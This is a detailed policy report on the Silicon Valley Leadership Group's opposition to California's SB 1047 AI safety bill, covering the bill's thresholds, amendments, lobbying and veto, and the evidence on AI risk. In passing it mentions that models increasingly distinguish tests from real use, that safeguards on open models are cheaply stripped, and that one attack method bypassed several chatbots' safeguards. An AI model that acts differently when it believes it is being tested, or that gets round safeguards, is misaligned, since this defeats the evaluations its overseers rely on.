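# Ahmad Thomas and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group's opposition to SB 1047

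## Ahmad Thomas, his organisation and the bill

Ahmad Thomas is the chief executive of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (SVLG), an association of employers in the San Francisco Bay Area, most of them technology companies. In 2024 SVLG opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. That month, SVLG and seven other organisations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. He did so on 29 September, and Thomas applauded the decision in a statement on SVLG's website.

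### Thomas's career

Thomas came to AI policy from public finance. He started out as lead adviser on finance and economic policy to Dianne Feinstein, then a US senator for California, and his work covered tax, financial services, the federal budget and labour. When the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2020) announced his appointment as its head, it credited him with helping to develop five bills that became law around the time of the Great Recession, including one that reformed mortgage lending practices. He first dealt with the group in those years, on tax and economic questions.

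Thomas then spent a decade at the bank Barclays, where he arranged borrowing for public infrastructure and social projects and led the teams that served the state of California and Silicon Valley's local governments. According to his official biography, Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Ahmad Thomas*, he managed more than $15 billion of debt there. The biography highlights the first "social bond" by a non-profit in the US municipal market, issued for the healthcare charity HealthRIGHT 360.

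Thomas took over at SVLG on 10 August 2020 from Carl Guardino, who had held the post for more than 23 years. SVLG said his priorities would be housing, transport, education and racial equity in the technology industry. AI was not on the list, which came out more than two years before ChatGPT.

### Who belongs to SVLG and who pays for it

David Packard of Hewlett-Packard founded SVLG in 1977, and it had 340 member companies when Thomas arrived. According to Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *About Us*, most members are technology companies, and the rest are businesses and institutions around them, such as banks, professional firms, hospitals, universities and non-profits. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Member Companies* lists Cisco, the chip-design firm Synopsys, Coca-Cola, Stanford University and the San Francisco 49ers. Very few members would ever spend $100 million on training a single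 AI model, roughly the threshold for falling under SB 1047.

Members pay dues in four tiers, set by global revenue, regional presence and size. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Member Impact* lists the benefits as access to officials, a hand in shaping public policy and the chance to sponsor events. Amazon "presented" the 2024 annual forum, according to the group's *Press Releases*. ProPublica's *The Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, drawn from tax filings, shows a modest revenue of $4.06 million in 2023 against expenses of $4.7 million, with liabilities exceeding assets by about $1.1 million. Cause IQ, a database of non-profit finances, classes $4.04 million of that revenue as "program services" and $22,400 as grants and contributions. Program services covers what an organisation earns from its own activities, so most of the group's revenue probably comes from membership dues and event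 sponsorships.

The chief executive and a board drawn from member organisations guide the group. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2026) named Tarkan Maner, president of the software company Nutanix, chair in September 2026.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's most recent board list, *Board Leadership*, includes companies that SB 1047 would have regulated, though it does not yet reflect Maner's appointment. It places a Google executive on the smaller executive board and a Meta executive on the full board, along with people from IBM, Adobe, Zoom and SAP. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kohler (2024) names three developers, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as both subject to the bill and opposed to it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the other leading AI start-up that the bill would have covered, is on the list.

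There is less evidence about the board in 2024. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Board of Directors*, an undated list, includes neither Google nor Meta. It appears to be older because it uses Zoom's former corporate name, and it is unclear whether it describes the board that sat during the fight over SB 1047. Other evidence shows Google's involvement in SVLG, since it was a member by May 2023 and co-chaired the group's working group on AI. There is no comparable evidence for Meta, and its present seat doesn't show that it had one in 2024.

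### The Institute for California AI Policy

That working group was SVLG's first organised effort on AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2023) launched it on 25 May 2023 under two member companies, Google and Johnson & Johnson, to produce material on AI for industry, policymakers and the public. In November the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2023) published the group's five principles for responsible AI:

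- **Human-centred:** designers should consider how people will use AI and how it will affect them, and should aim to keep humans as the final arbiter.
- **Explainable outcomes:** explanations of results should be accurate and suit the user, and people should know when AI is involved.
- **Equitable:** AI should avoid perpetuating unfair bias, and training data should be rigorous.
- **Secure:** systems should resist unauthorised access and protect sensitive information.
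- **Risk mitigation:** laws and regulations on AI should be balanced, and should weigh benefits against the challenges of each use.

Unlike the others, the fifth is addressed to lawmakers and, despite its name, requires nothing of the people who build AI. The other four are aims with no numbers, tests or deadlines, so almost any bill could be read as consistent with them. SB 1047's duties on cybersecurity and emergency shutdown arguably serve the "secure" and "human-centred" aims quite well, so an opponent of the bill would have to rely on the fifth.

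In December 2023 SVLG's charitable foundation turned this work into a standing body, the Institute for California AI Policy (ICAP), which Thomas's biography credits him with creating. According to its founding text, which survives as the World Economic Forum's *Institute for California AI Policy-Silicon Valley Leadership Group*, ICAP was to be the technology economy's "unified voice" on AI in Sacramento, the state capital, and to argue there for principles "that don't hinder innovation". It was also to provide education, conduct research and bring experts together.

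The Silicon Valley Leadership Group (2024) expected the legislature to take up more than a dozen AI bills in 2024. ICAP's programme for the year included plans for members-only meetings with the legislators who wrote the important ones, a day for members to demonstrate their products to Sacramento leaders, a board of outside experts, visits for local officials, a fellowship and research on the workforce. The main event was the group's annual Advocacy Day, held in Sacramento on 6 March with AI as the theme (Silicon Valley Leadership Group, 2024). Those scheduled to take part included eight legislators, Newsom's deputy chief of staff, and Amy Tong, who ran the Government Operations Agency, which the final SB 1047 would have put in charge of its rule-making. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was not among the names announced.

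This access did not guarantee agreement. One of the eight legislators was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Three months later, in its analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and the bare minimum Californians should expect.

ICAP has since gained its own executive director, Ziyang David Fan, formerly of PayPal and the World Economic Forum. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *SVLG Names Ziyang David Fan First-Ever Executive Director* introduced him as head of a seven-person team. Much of the current work listed in Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Institute for CA AI Policy* concerns AI adoption: helping cities use AI in public services, preparing the workforce, and training policymakers through an "AI Academy" with the California Council on Science and Technology. ICAP now describes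 itself as a non-partisan platform where the public and private sectors meet. It still comments on policy. Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *Statement from SVLG's ICAP Executive Director Ziyang David Fan* responded to Newsom's executive order on how the state buys AI.

### What SB 1047 would have done

Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill with three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The description below is based on the final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

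The bill applied to "covered models". A newly trained model counted as one only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. Elsewhere, the bill defines a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the maximum.

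A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further on new data. The fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could revise both operation counts, but not the dollar figures, which changed only with inflation.

When the Assembly passed the bill, the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024) noted that no existing model reached the operations threshold but that the next generation probably would. The firm also read the bill as covering any developer that offered its services in California, wherever its headquarters were, so a developer could not have avoided the bill just by moving out of the state.

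**Which harms.** The duties all refer to "critical harm", and the bar for that was high. It meant one of the following, caused or materially enabled by a covered model or a derivative of one:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious enough crime if a person did it;
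- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially add to that software's ability to do damage. It also did not cover discrimination, fraud or deepfakes unless they reached this scale.

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, and be able to promptly shut down both the training and every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for the risk of critical harm, when it would order a shutdown, and how it would meet its duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Senior staff had to take responsibility for the protocol, and the developer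 had to publish a redacted version and send it to the state Attorney General.

Before a model was released to the public or used for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place, and make it possible to trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model.

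The bill also required annual audits by an independent firm from 2026, an annual compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and safety incident reports within 72 hours. It protected employees who took concerns to the state. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, so the bill applied to cloud companies too.

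Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue for damages or a court order. Developers could be fined only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines were capped at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a developer that had followed its own protocol could still lose.

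If a company trained a hypothetical Model A with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million, the model would meet both thresholds. Every duty above would apply, and the maximum fine would be $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a repeat. A hypothetical Model B, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, would cost $45 million at the same prices and meet neither threshold. Its developer would have no duties under the bill's rules for covered models, even if that developer were Google, because the thresholds depended on the model's compute and cost, not the company's size. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning Model A would not count as a developer.

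If the price of computing halved, a second run as large as Model A's would cost $75 million, and the bill would not cover it even though it was twice the operations threshold. Cheaper computing would have steadily narrowed the bill's reach, and the agency had no power to correct for it.

### How the text changed

The bill that reached Newsom differed a good deal from the one that entered committee in the spring. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the 20 March version.

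| | March 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance on benchmarks; no minimum cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Central safety test | Could the developer "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability? | Did the developer take reasonable care? |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The Attorney General; a nine-member board to approve the Government Operations Agency's rules |
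| False safety claims | Safety determination certified under penalty of perjury | Signed compliance statement, no perjury clause |
| Audits | As appropriate | Independent and annual from 2026 |
| Basis for fines | Development cost, excluding labour | Cost of training compute |

The first row matters most for smaller companies. Under the March wording, Model B could have been a covered model, however little it cost, if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as models above the threshold. By June the text included a $100 million floor, which removed that possibility.

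Under the June version of the bill, a developer's protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. By the end of August the standard had become reasonable care, which shifted the test from the result to the developer's conduct. Reasonable care is also the more familiar idea, since California law already holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Some supporters of regulation saw the change as a loss, and Kohler records their complaint that the amendments had left a watered-down compromise.

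The June version of the bill kept the Frontier Model Division, the proposed regulator, but moved it to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board. The final version dropped the division and enlarged the board to nine members, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and experts on weapons and AI safety. The state would still have had a new body for frontier AI, but without new enforcement staff.

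Some amendments made the bill stricter for industry. Under the March text, a developer that could certify its model as safe before training was exempt from most of the other duties. The June amendments removed that exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to write a protocol and test. Later amendments moved the start of mandatory outside audits from 2028, the date in the June text, to 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a record of the bill's versions, dates the last two rounds of amendment to 19 and 22 August, so anyone judging SB 1047 that month had to check which version they were reading.

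Under a provision in its final version, SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law preempted it, meaning where federal law displaced state law on the same subject. According to Kohler, Wiener went further and said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his bill.

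## What the group did in 2024 and how Thomas answered the veto

SVLG joined the opposition to SB 1047 late, and mostly signed letters that other groups organised. Thomas's statement on the veto is the only known text about the bill that SVLG issued on its own.

### From the Senate committees to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Business groups had organised against it by 26 March, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and seven other associations wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee. SVLG did not sign, and the committee did not list it among the opponents in its analysis for the 2 April hearing.

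SVLG was also silent on 23 April, when a second Senate committee heard the bill. After the main witnesses spoke, the chair invited anyone else in the room to state their name, organisation and position. CalMatters' transcript, *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), records only two opponents, the chamber and the technology trade association TechNet.

SVLG had joined them by 8 May, when the chamber's coalition wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee and Peter Leroe-Muñoz, SVLG's general counsel, signed for the group. This is the earliest documented date for SVLG's opposition, though it may have registered a position in the two weeks before. Most of the letter's text carried over from March, so SVLG was endorsing a case others had already written. The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

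In its analysis for 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SVLG as one of 19 organisations in outright opposition. It listed only two groups, the software trade association BSA and California Life Sciences, as opposed "unless amended", meaning they would change their position if the bill's author made particular changes. SVLG could have taken that position too, and it would have fitted better with Thomas's later claim that the group shared the bill's aims.

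The coalition letter became public on 28 August, as the Assembly prepared to vote. It went to Newsom, not to the legislators, and asked him to veto a bill that had not yet passed. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) names the eight signatories:

- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition that calls itself centre-left
- Bay Area Council
- Context Fund
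- Engine
- NetChoice
- R Street Institute
- Silicon Valley Leadership Group
- TechFreedom

Chamber of Progress published the letter after the news site Axios had seen it. A news item reproduced in R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* likewise puts Chamber of Progress first and SVLG among the "other groups". Who drafted the letter isn't public.

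The Assembly passed the bill the same day by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, so the bill had enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly.

On 6 September, SVLG signed a second veto request, this time with 13 other organisations. The letter, organised by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), was longer and harsher than the August one. The signatories quoted Newsom's own warning at a Berkeley symposium about the danger of over-regulating AI. They also told him that no amendment could have fixed the bill because it was "broken at its core".

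### Lobbying records and the louder opponents

There is no known letter from SVLG alone, and it is unclear whether anyone from the group testified at the bill's later hearings. The group does testify regularly in Sacramento. Its profile in CalMatters' Digital Democracy database has 57 entries for testimony, from 2015 to 2018 and from 2023 onwards.

No state lobbying disclosure has surfaced in which SVLG names SB 1047, and there is no dollar figure for its campaign against the bill. Even a filing that named the bill would not have to give that figure, because organisations that employ lobbyists in California report their total spending each quarter and don't have to break it down by bill, as LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* explains. Amazon and IBM both named SB 1047 in filings reproduced in California Target Book's *AB 1008*, a page on another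 bill, but neither filing gives the company's position or the amount it spent on the issue.

SVLG was a small participant, whatever it spent. Its entire revenue for 2023 was about $4 million, while the $168 million in LAist's title covers lobbying on every subject over a single summer. Google spent part of its lobbying budget opposing Wiener's bill. Google and Meta also wrote to lawmakers directly, and The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California".

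OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, urged Newsom not to sign the bill. Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song calling for a veto. Neither the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* nor Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, mentions SVLG. Brice reports that Anthropic declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. SVLG was therefore more hostile to the bill than Anthropic, one of the few companies that would have had to obey it.

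The bill also had prominent supporters, including Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 125 figures from the entertainment industry. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was". There is no public evidence that this person was from SVLG.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly to its thresholds, which selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. He thought regulation should follow the actual risk. Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and a law that did not cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". Large models, meanwhile, would face strict standards even for "the most basic functions". The bill's standards did not depend on whether a system was deployed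 in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

He also complained that the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But Wiener had offered an empirical argument for the threshold, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in the spring. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute, and that the largest models of the time had used about 10^25 operations. Safety tests had found warning signs in those models but no hazardous capabilities yet, so he considered it prudent to start testing at 10^26, the figure that President Biden had used in his 2023 executive order on AI.

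On this account, the threshold was meant to determine which models needed testing, not which were dangerous. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about evidence, but it doesn't address the point about smaller models, which could still have reached the public untested.

Newsom's preferred approach also has a gap. Someone could use a general-purpose chatbot deployed in an ordinary setting to get help with a biological weapon. Rules based only on intended use would not cover that case, which was one of the main reasons for the bill.

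Newsom agreed with Wiener in much of his veto message. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. He disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve". He took the danger more seriously than SVLG and its co-signatories, who had told him a month earlier that the mass-casualty harms in the bill were "theoretical".

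### Thomas's statement

On 30 September, the day after the veto, Thomas applauded Newsom's decision in *Statement from SVLG CEO Ahmad Thomas on Veto of California AI Bill*. He wrote that "throughout this process" SVLG had shared a concern that the bill would have "a chilling effect" on responsible AI development and deployment. SVLG's documented opposition began three months after Wiener introduced the bill, though the group may well have been worried from the start.

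In his statement, which is four short paragraphs long, Thomas didn't identify any provision that SVLG wanted to remove or change. He did not mention the thresholds, the audits, the shutdown requirement or the developers' liability. He also wavered on how bad the bill was, saying first that it "would have" had a chilling effect and three sentences later only that it "had the potential to create unnecessary burdens".

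Thomas wrote that those burdens would have fallen on companies working on "medicine, disaster prevention, or climate change". SB 1047 did not regulate by industry, so a medical company would have had a developer's duties only if it trained a covered model or fine-tuned one on a very large scale. It might still have suffered indirectly, for instance if developers had become less willing to release their models openly. The chamber's coalition made that argument at some length in September. Thomas may have had it in mind, but he did not state it.

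Thomas's most conciliatory line was that SVLG had been "fully aligned with the aims of the proposal" and objected to the bill "as written", which suggests that the problem was the drafting. Three weeks earlier, SVLG had signed a letter saying that the bill was beyond repair. SVLG could hold both views if it wanted safe AI but rejected any law that regulates how companies develop models. But someone who read only Thomas's statement would think SVLG had been much closer to supporting the bill than its registered position and letters show.

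Thomas promised "constructive dialogue" through ICAP, whose name is slightly wrong in his statement, and a "balanced approach" to oversight. He did not say what rules SVLG would accept. An edition of his LinkedIn newsletter from about a month later, SV-AI's *AI National Security Memo, CA's Growing Innovation Economy, AI Combats Extreme Heat*, doesn't mention SB 1047, judging by a copy on another website. It welcomes ICAP's first two fellows, who were to develop an AI curriculum for community colleges.

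### How the two explanations compare

The September letter belongs in the comparison because SVLG signed it and because it covers ground that Thomas left out.

| | California Chamber of Commerce letter, co-signed by SVLG | Thomas | Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger | Threats do not appear imminent | Shares the bill's aims | The state cannot wait for a catastrophe |
| Model size as the trigger | Both too broad and too narrow | Not mentioned | The main objection |
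| Innovation | Potentially "devastating" for the whole AI ecosystem | A "chilling effect" and unnecessary burdens | A possible cost, to weigh against safety |
| California acting alone | Prefers federal rules | Not mentioned | May well be justified |
| Next step | An executive order or a new bill, perhaps based on federal safety standards | Dialogue through ICAP | Work with legislators and experts, including on legislation |

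Thomas and Newsom agreed that the bill could hold back useful technology and that some oversight was necessary. Thomas didn't mention Newsom's main reason in his statement, although SVLG had signed on to a version of it with the chamber's coalition, which had argued since March that size was a poor measure of risk. That overlap doesn't show that the coalition persuaded Newsom, since he could have heard the same point from many other people.

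Thomas wanted fewer burdens on companies, but a law that addressed Newsom's criticism could regulate more of them, because it would cover smaller models and systems that make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. SVLG's members include banks and hospitals, which do both. SB 1047 posed little direct threat to most SVLG members, and a bill designed to meet Newsom's objections might have affected them more.

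### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he argued that developers' voluntary safety commitments were unenforceable and that, with Congress paralysed, the companies now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers. The chamber's coalition had cited those same commitments as evidence of its members' good faith.

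Wiener found Newsom's criticisms contradictory and summarized them as a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". That is a little unfair, because a law could both leave out dangerous small models and burden harmless uses of large ones, and Newsom was accusing the bill of both. Wiener's complaint about the timing was stronger. He said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text, and the objection about model size had been in the chamber's letters for six months.

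Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the veto on the influence of a "deep pocketed tech industry" but did not name SVLG. Wiener did not attack the industry groups that had asked for the veto. He welcomed Newsom's acknowledgement that the risks were real and said he looked forward to working with the governor's new group of AI experts in the next session. The group's leader, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047.

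## The arguments against the bill and how well they hold

In his statement, Thomas argued only that SB 1047 would chill AI development. SVLG's other arguments are in letters it co-signed. NetChoice (2024), another signatory, published the August 2024 coalition letter, which presents those arguments in about two pages.

### Regulating development instead of misuse

The signatories mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They argued that developers can't supervise every user, so the law should target the people who do harm. They quoted eight Californian members of Congress, who had told Newsom that it was unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products".

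The final bill required reasonable care rather than complete control. A developer that had tested its model well for the ability to attack a power grid, and had built good safeguards, would have had a decent defence even if someone used the model to carry out such an attack. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody had to "prove" anything or fully prevent all harms.

The quotation was also out of date. The eight members wrote on 15 August, and four days later two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), acknowledged that the Assembly had since amended the bill substantially. The earlier text required "reasonable assurance" and, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), expressly distinguished this from full or practical certainty. Lofgren and Eshoo still opposed the amended bill, so the coalition did not misrepresent their position.

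Supporters' more basic reply was that rules against misuse don't stop the most dangerous users. The blog Astral Codex Ten imagines Meta training a model that al-Qaeda then adapts for terrorism, and asks whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations. Anthropic (2024) made a milder version of the point to Newsom on 21 August, arguing that developers' precautions could greatly reduce later misuse and that the bill encouraged such precautions by tying a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol.

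The coalition's objection is stronger against the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That clause does not mention care, so a developer could arguably have taken every sensible precaution and still broken it. A court would probably have weighed much the same facts whether or not the clause mentioned care, but a cautious company lawyer might not have relied on that.

Under the bill's text, the Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, before critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Brookings says the Attorney General could sue only after that point, which is roughly true of fines but not of injunctions. Anthropic also read the bill as allowing early injunctions and called the power "a vector for overreach".

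Open models are the hardest case for the bill's supporters. Once developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can't take them back. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill didn't require developers to shut down copies outside their control, but a jury could have found that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless.

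Lofgren and Eshoo feared developers would respond to the bill by keeping their best models closed. They argued that a model released openly in another state would reach California through the internet anyway. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. Their argument about other states is weak because the bill covered any developer offering services in California, though it is stronger for a foreign developer with no business there. Controls on physical tools would do little about cyberattacks.

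### "Entirely theoretical" harms

The coalition wrote that the harms in the bill were "entirely theoretical", because there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. It also cited "the latest independent academic research" to claim that large language models pose no existential threat to humanity.

The citation leads to a science news site, and the quoted sentence opens a press release, the University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt studied "emergent abilities", meaning skills that models seem to acquire without explicit training. According to the release, they ran thousands of experiments, including some on tasks new to the models. They concluded that the models' apparent new skills came from memory, fluency in language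 and the ability to follow instructions and examples in the prompt. On this view, a larger model won't start reasoning and planning in dangerous ways by itself.

That finding applies to one part of the bill, the harm done by a model acting with limited human oversight. It has little relevance to weapons or most cyberattacks, where a person gives the instructions and would want a model that follows them well.

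The release notes that people can still misuse the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". The coalition left this out. The policy view of her co-author Harish Tayyar Madabushi did support the coalition's case, since he thought it premature to regulate on the basis of existential threats. But SB 1047 would have covered harms far short of human extinction, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage.

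The researchers also thought language models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills, a forecast that has held up poorly. *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) repeated the underlying view in February 2025. Later that year, leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

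Evidence about weapons has also moved on. Writing for the group of AI experts that Newsom convened at the time of the veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found growing evidence that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They relied heavily on developers' own tests:

- In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.
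- In May Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.
- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

A worrying test result doesn't prove that a model would help in a real attack, though. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described the evidence on biological weapons as "limited and contested", and the developers' extra safeguards as a precaution. The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which randomly assigned novices to do complex biology tasks with or without access to language models. Those with access were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. However, so few people in either group finished that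 the result is hard to interpret, and the novices with AI tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) reports that there is now strong evidence of AI-related cyberattacks and fraud, but little real-world evidence of catastrophic risks, which are inferred mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

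The coalition's factual claim about mass casualties seems to have remained true for more than two years, but the coalition drew too much from it. The fact that something has not happened is a reason to think it unlikely, but does not show that it is impossible. The claim was even weaker as an argument against SB 1047, because the bill was aimed at models larger than any that existed. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the general point with nuclear weapons, since people can predict the damage one would do without watching it explode.

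Lofgren and Eshoo had a better argument than the coalition's. They thought the science of AI safety was too immature to support the law, because the necessary standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". Later evidence partly supports them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models have become harder to test reliably before release, and they more often distinguish tests from real use.

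Anthropic agreed that the field was young, but concluded that the law should require a safety process and let developers decide most of its contents. The final bill did roughly that. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, so writing one was evidently feasible, though this doesn't show how good the frameworks are.

### The price of computing

The $100 million threshold depended on the "average market prices of cloud compute". The signatories objected that big customers negotiate their own prices, so the average would be "difficult to impossible" to determine and developers would be at the mercy of regulators.

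Suppose a developer trains a model for 40 million chip-hours on chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. That comes to 1.44 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the bill's other threshold. Suppose also that the list price is $3.00 per chip-hour and that favoured customers get 30 per cent off.

| Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run | Over $100 million? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| List price | $3.00 | $120 million | Yes |
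| Average, if half of all chip-hours sell at list price | $2.55 | $102 million | Yes |
| Average, if 40 per cent sell at list price | $2.46 | $98.4 million | No |
| Discounted price | $2.10 | $84 million | No |

The coalition was right that the bill's cost threshold was ambiguous. The bill calculated the cost of a training run from the average market price of computing, not the developer's own discounted price. But that average depends on private contracts, and a small change in the mix of contracts can put the same run above or below the threshold.

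The consequences were smaller than the argument suggested. Under the bill's text, the developer assessed the training cost and only had to do so reasonably, and the state agency could not change the $100 million threshold. In the example, the choice between list and discounted prices matters only for runs of between about 33 million and 48 million chip-hours, because larger runs cost more than $100 million at either price and smaller runs cost less.

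The criticism would have been stronger against the bill's penalty clause. It set fines as a percentage of the same computing cost, again at average market prices, but did not leave the estimate to the developer. In the example, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $12 million at list price and $10.2 million at an average of $2.55.

In an interview quoted in Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also asked whether researchers' salaries, data and earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million threshold. Salaries and data clearly didn't, since the bill counted only the cost of computing power. It is less clear whether earlier runs did.

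### Compliance costs and the chilling effect

The coalition predicted "burdensome compliance costs" and less investment, but gave no figure for either. The study by Encina Advisors, a consultancy, comes closest to an economic case against the bill. It is dated 12 August 2024, and the California Chamber of Commerce publicised it nine days later in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024). Neither document lists a funder, though the study is hosted on one of the chamber's websites.

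Encina Advisors concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industries would close or leave the state. It did not estimate how many companies, jobs or dollars that meant, saying the industry was too new. It collected published figures on the size of the industry, such as the $27.4 billion that investors put into Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023, and argued that the bill created legal uncertainty. Those figures don't show how much of the industry California would have lost because of the bill.

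Some of the study's figures are wrong or misleading. It describes a rise in capital gains tax revenue from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 per cent, when it is about 132 per cent, and the chamber repeated the mistake. The study also counts 111,259 jobs as part of an "AI-related industry", but the category covers research and development across the physical, engineering and life sciences. Its case that start-ups had reason to worry relies on the interview with a16z, which was campaigning against the bill. A company also could not have escaped the bill just by leaving California.

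The study is stronger on large developers. It cites 2023 research in which a single attack method got past the safeguards of several leading chatbots. A developer aware of this might have struggled to say with confidence that no unreasonable risk remained, which was the condition for releasing a model.

Supporters replied that very few companies would have had to comply. According to Brookings, the claim that the bill directly applied to start-ups, small businesses and academics may be the most widespread misrepresentation of it. One of Brookings' examples comes from Chamber of Progress, which signed the coalition letter. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) added that the required risk assessments broadly matched what the large developers already claimed to do.

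The uncertainty the coalition described was real, but Anthropic, which expected to be covered by the bill, judged it manageable. It thought the burden was "feasible" and that the amendments had greatly reduced the threat to innovation. It still objected to the unclear role of auditors, the short deadline for reporting incidents and whistleblower protections it considered open to abuse, among other things. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so complying would have been easier for it than for a newcomer.

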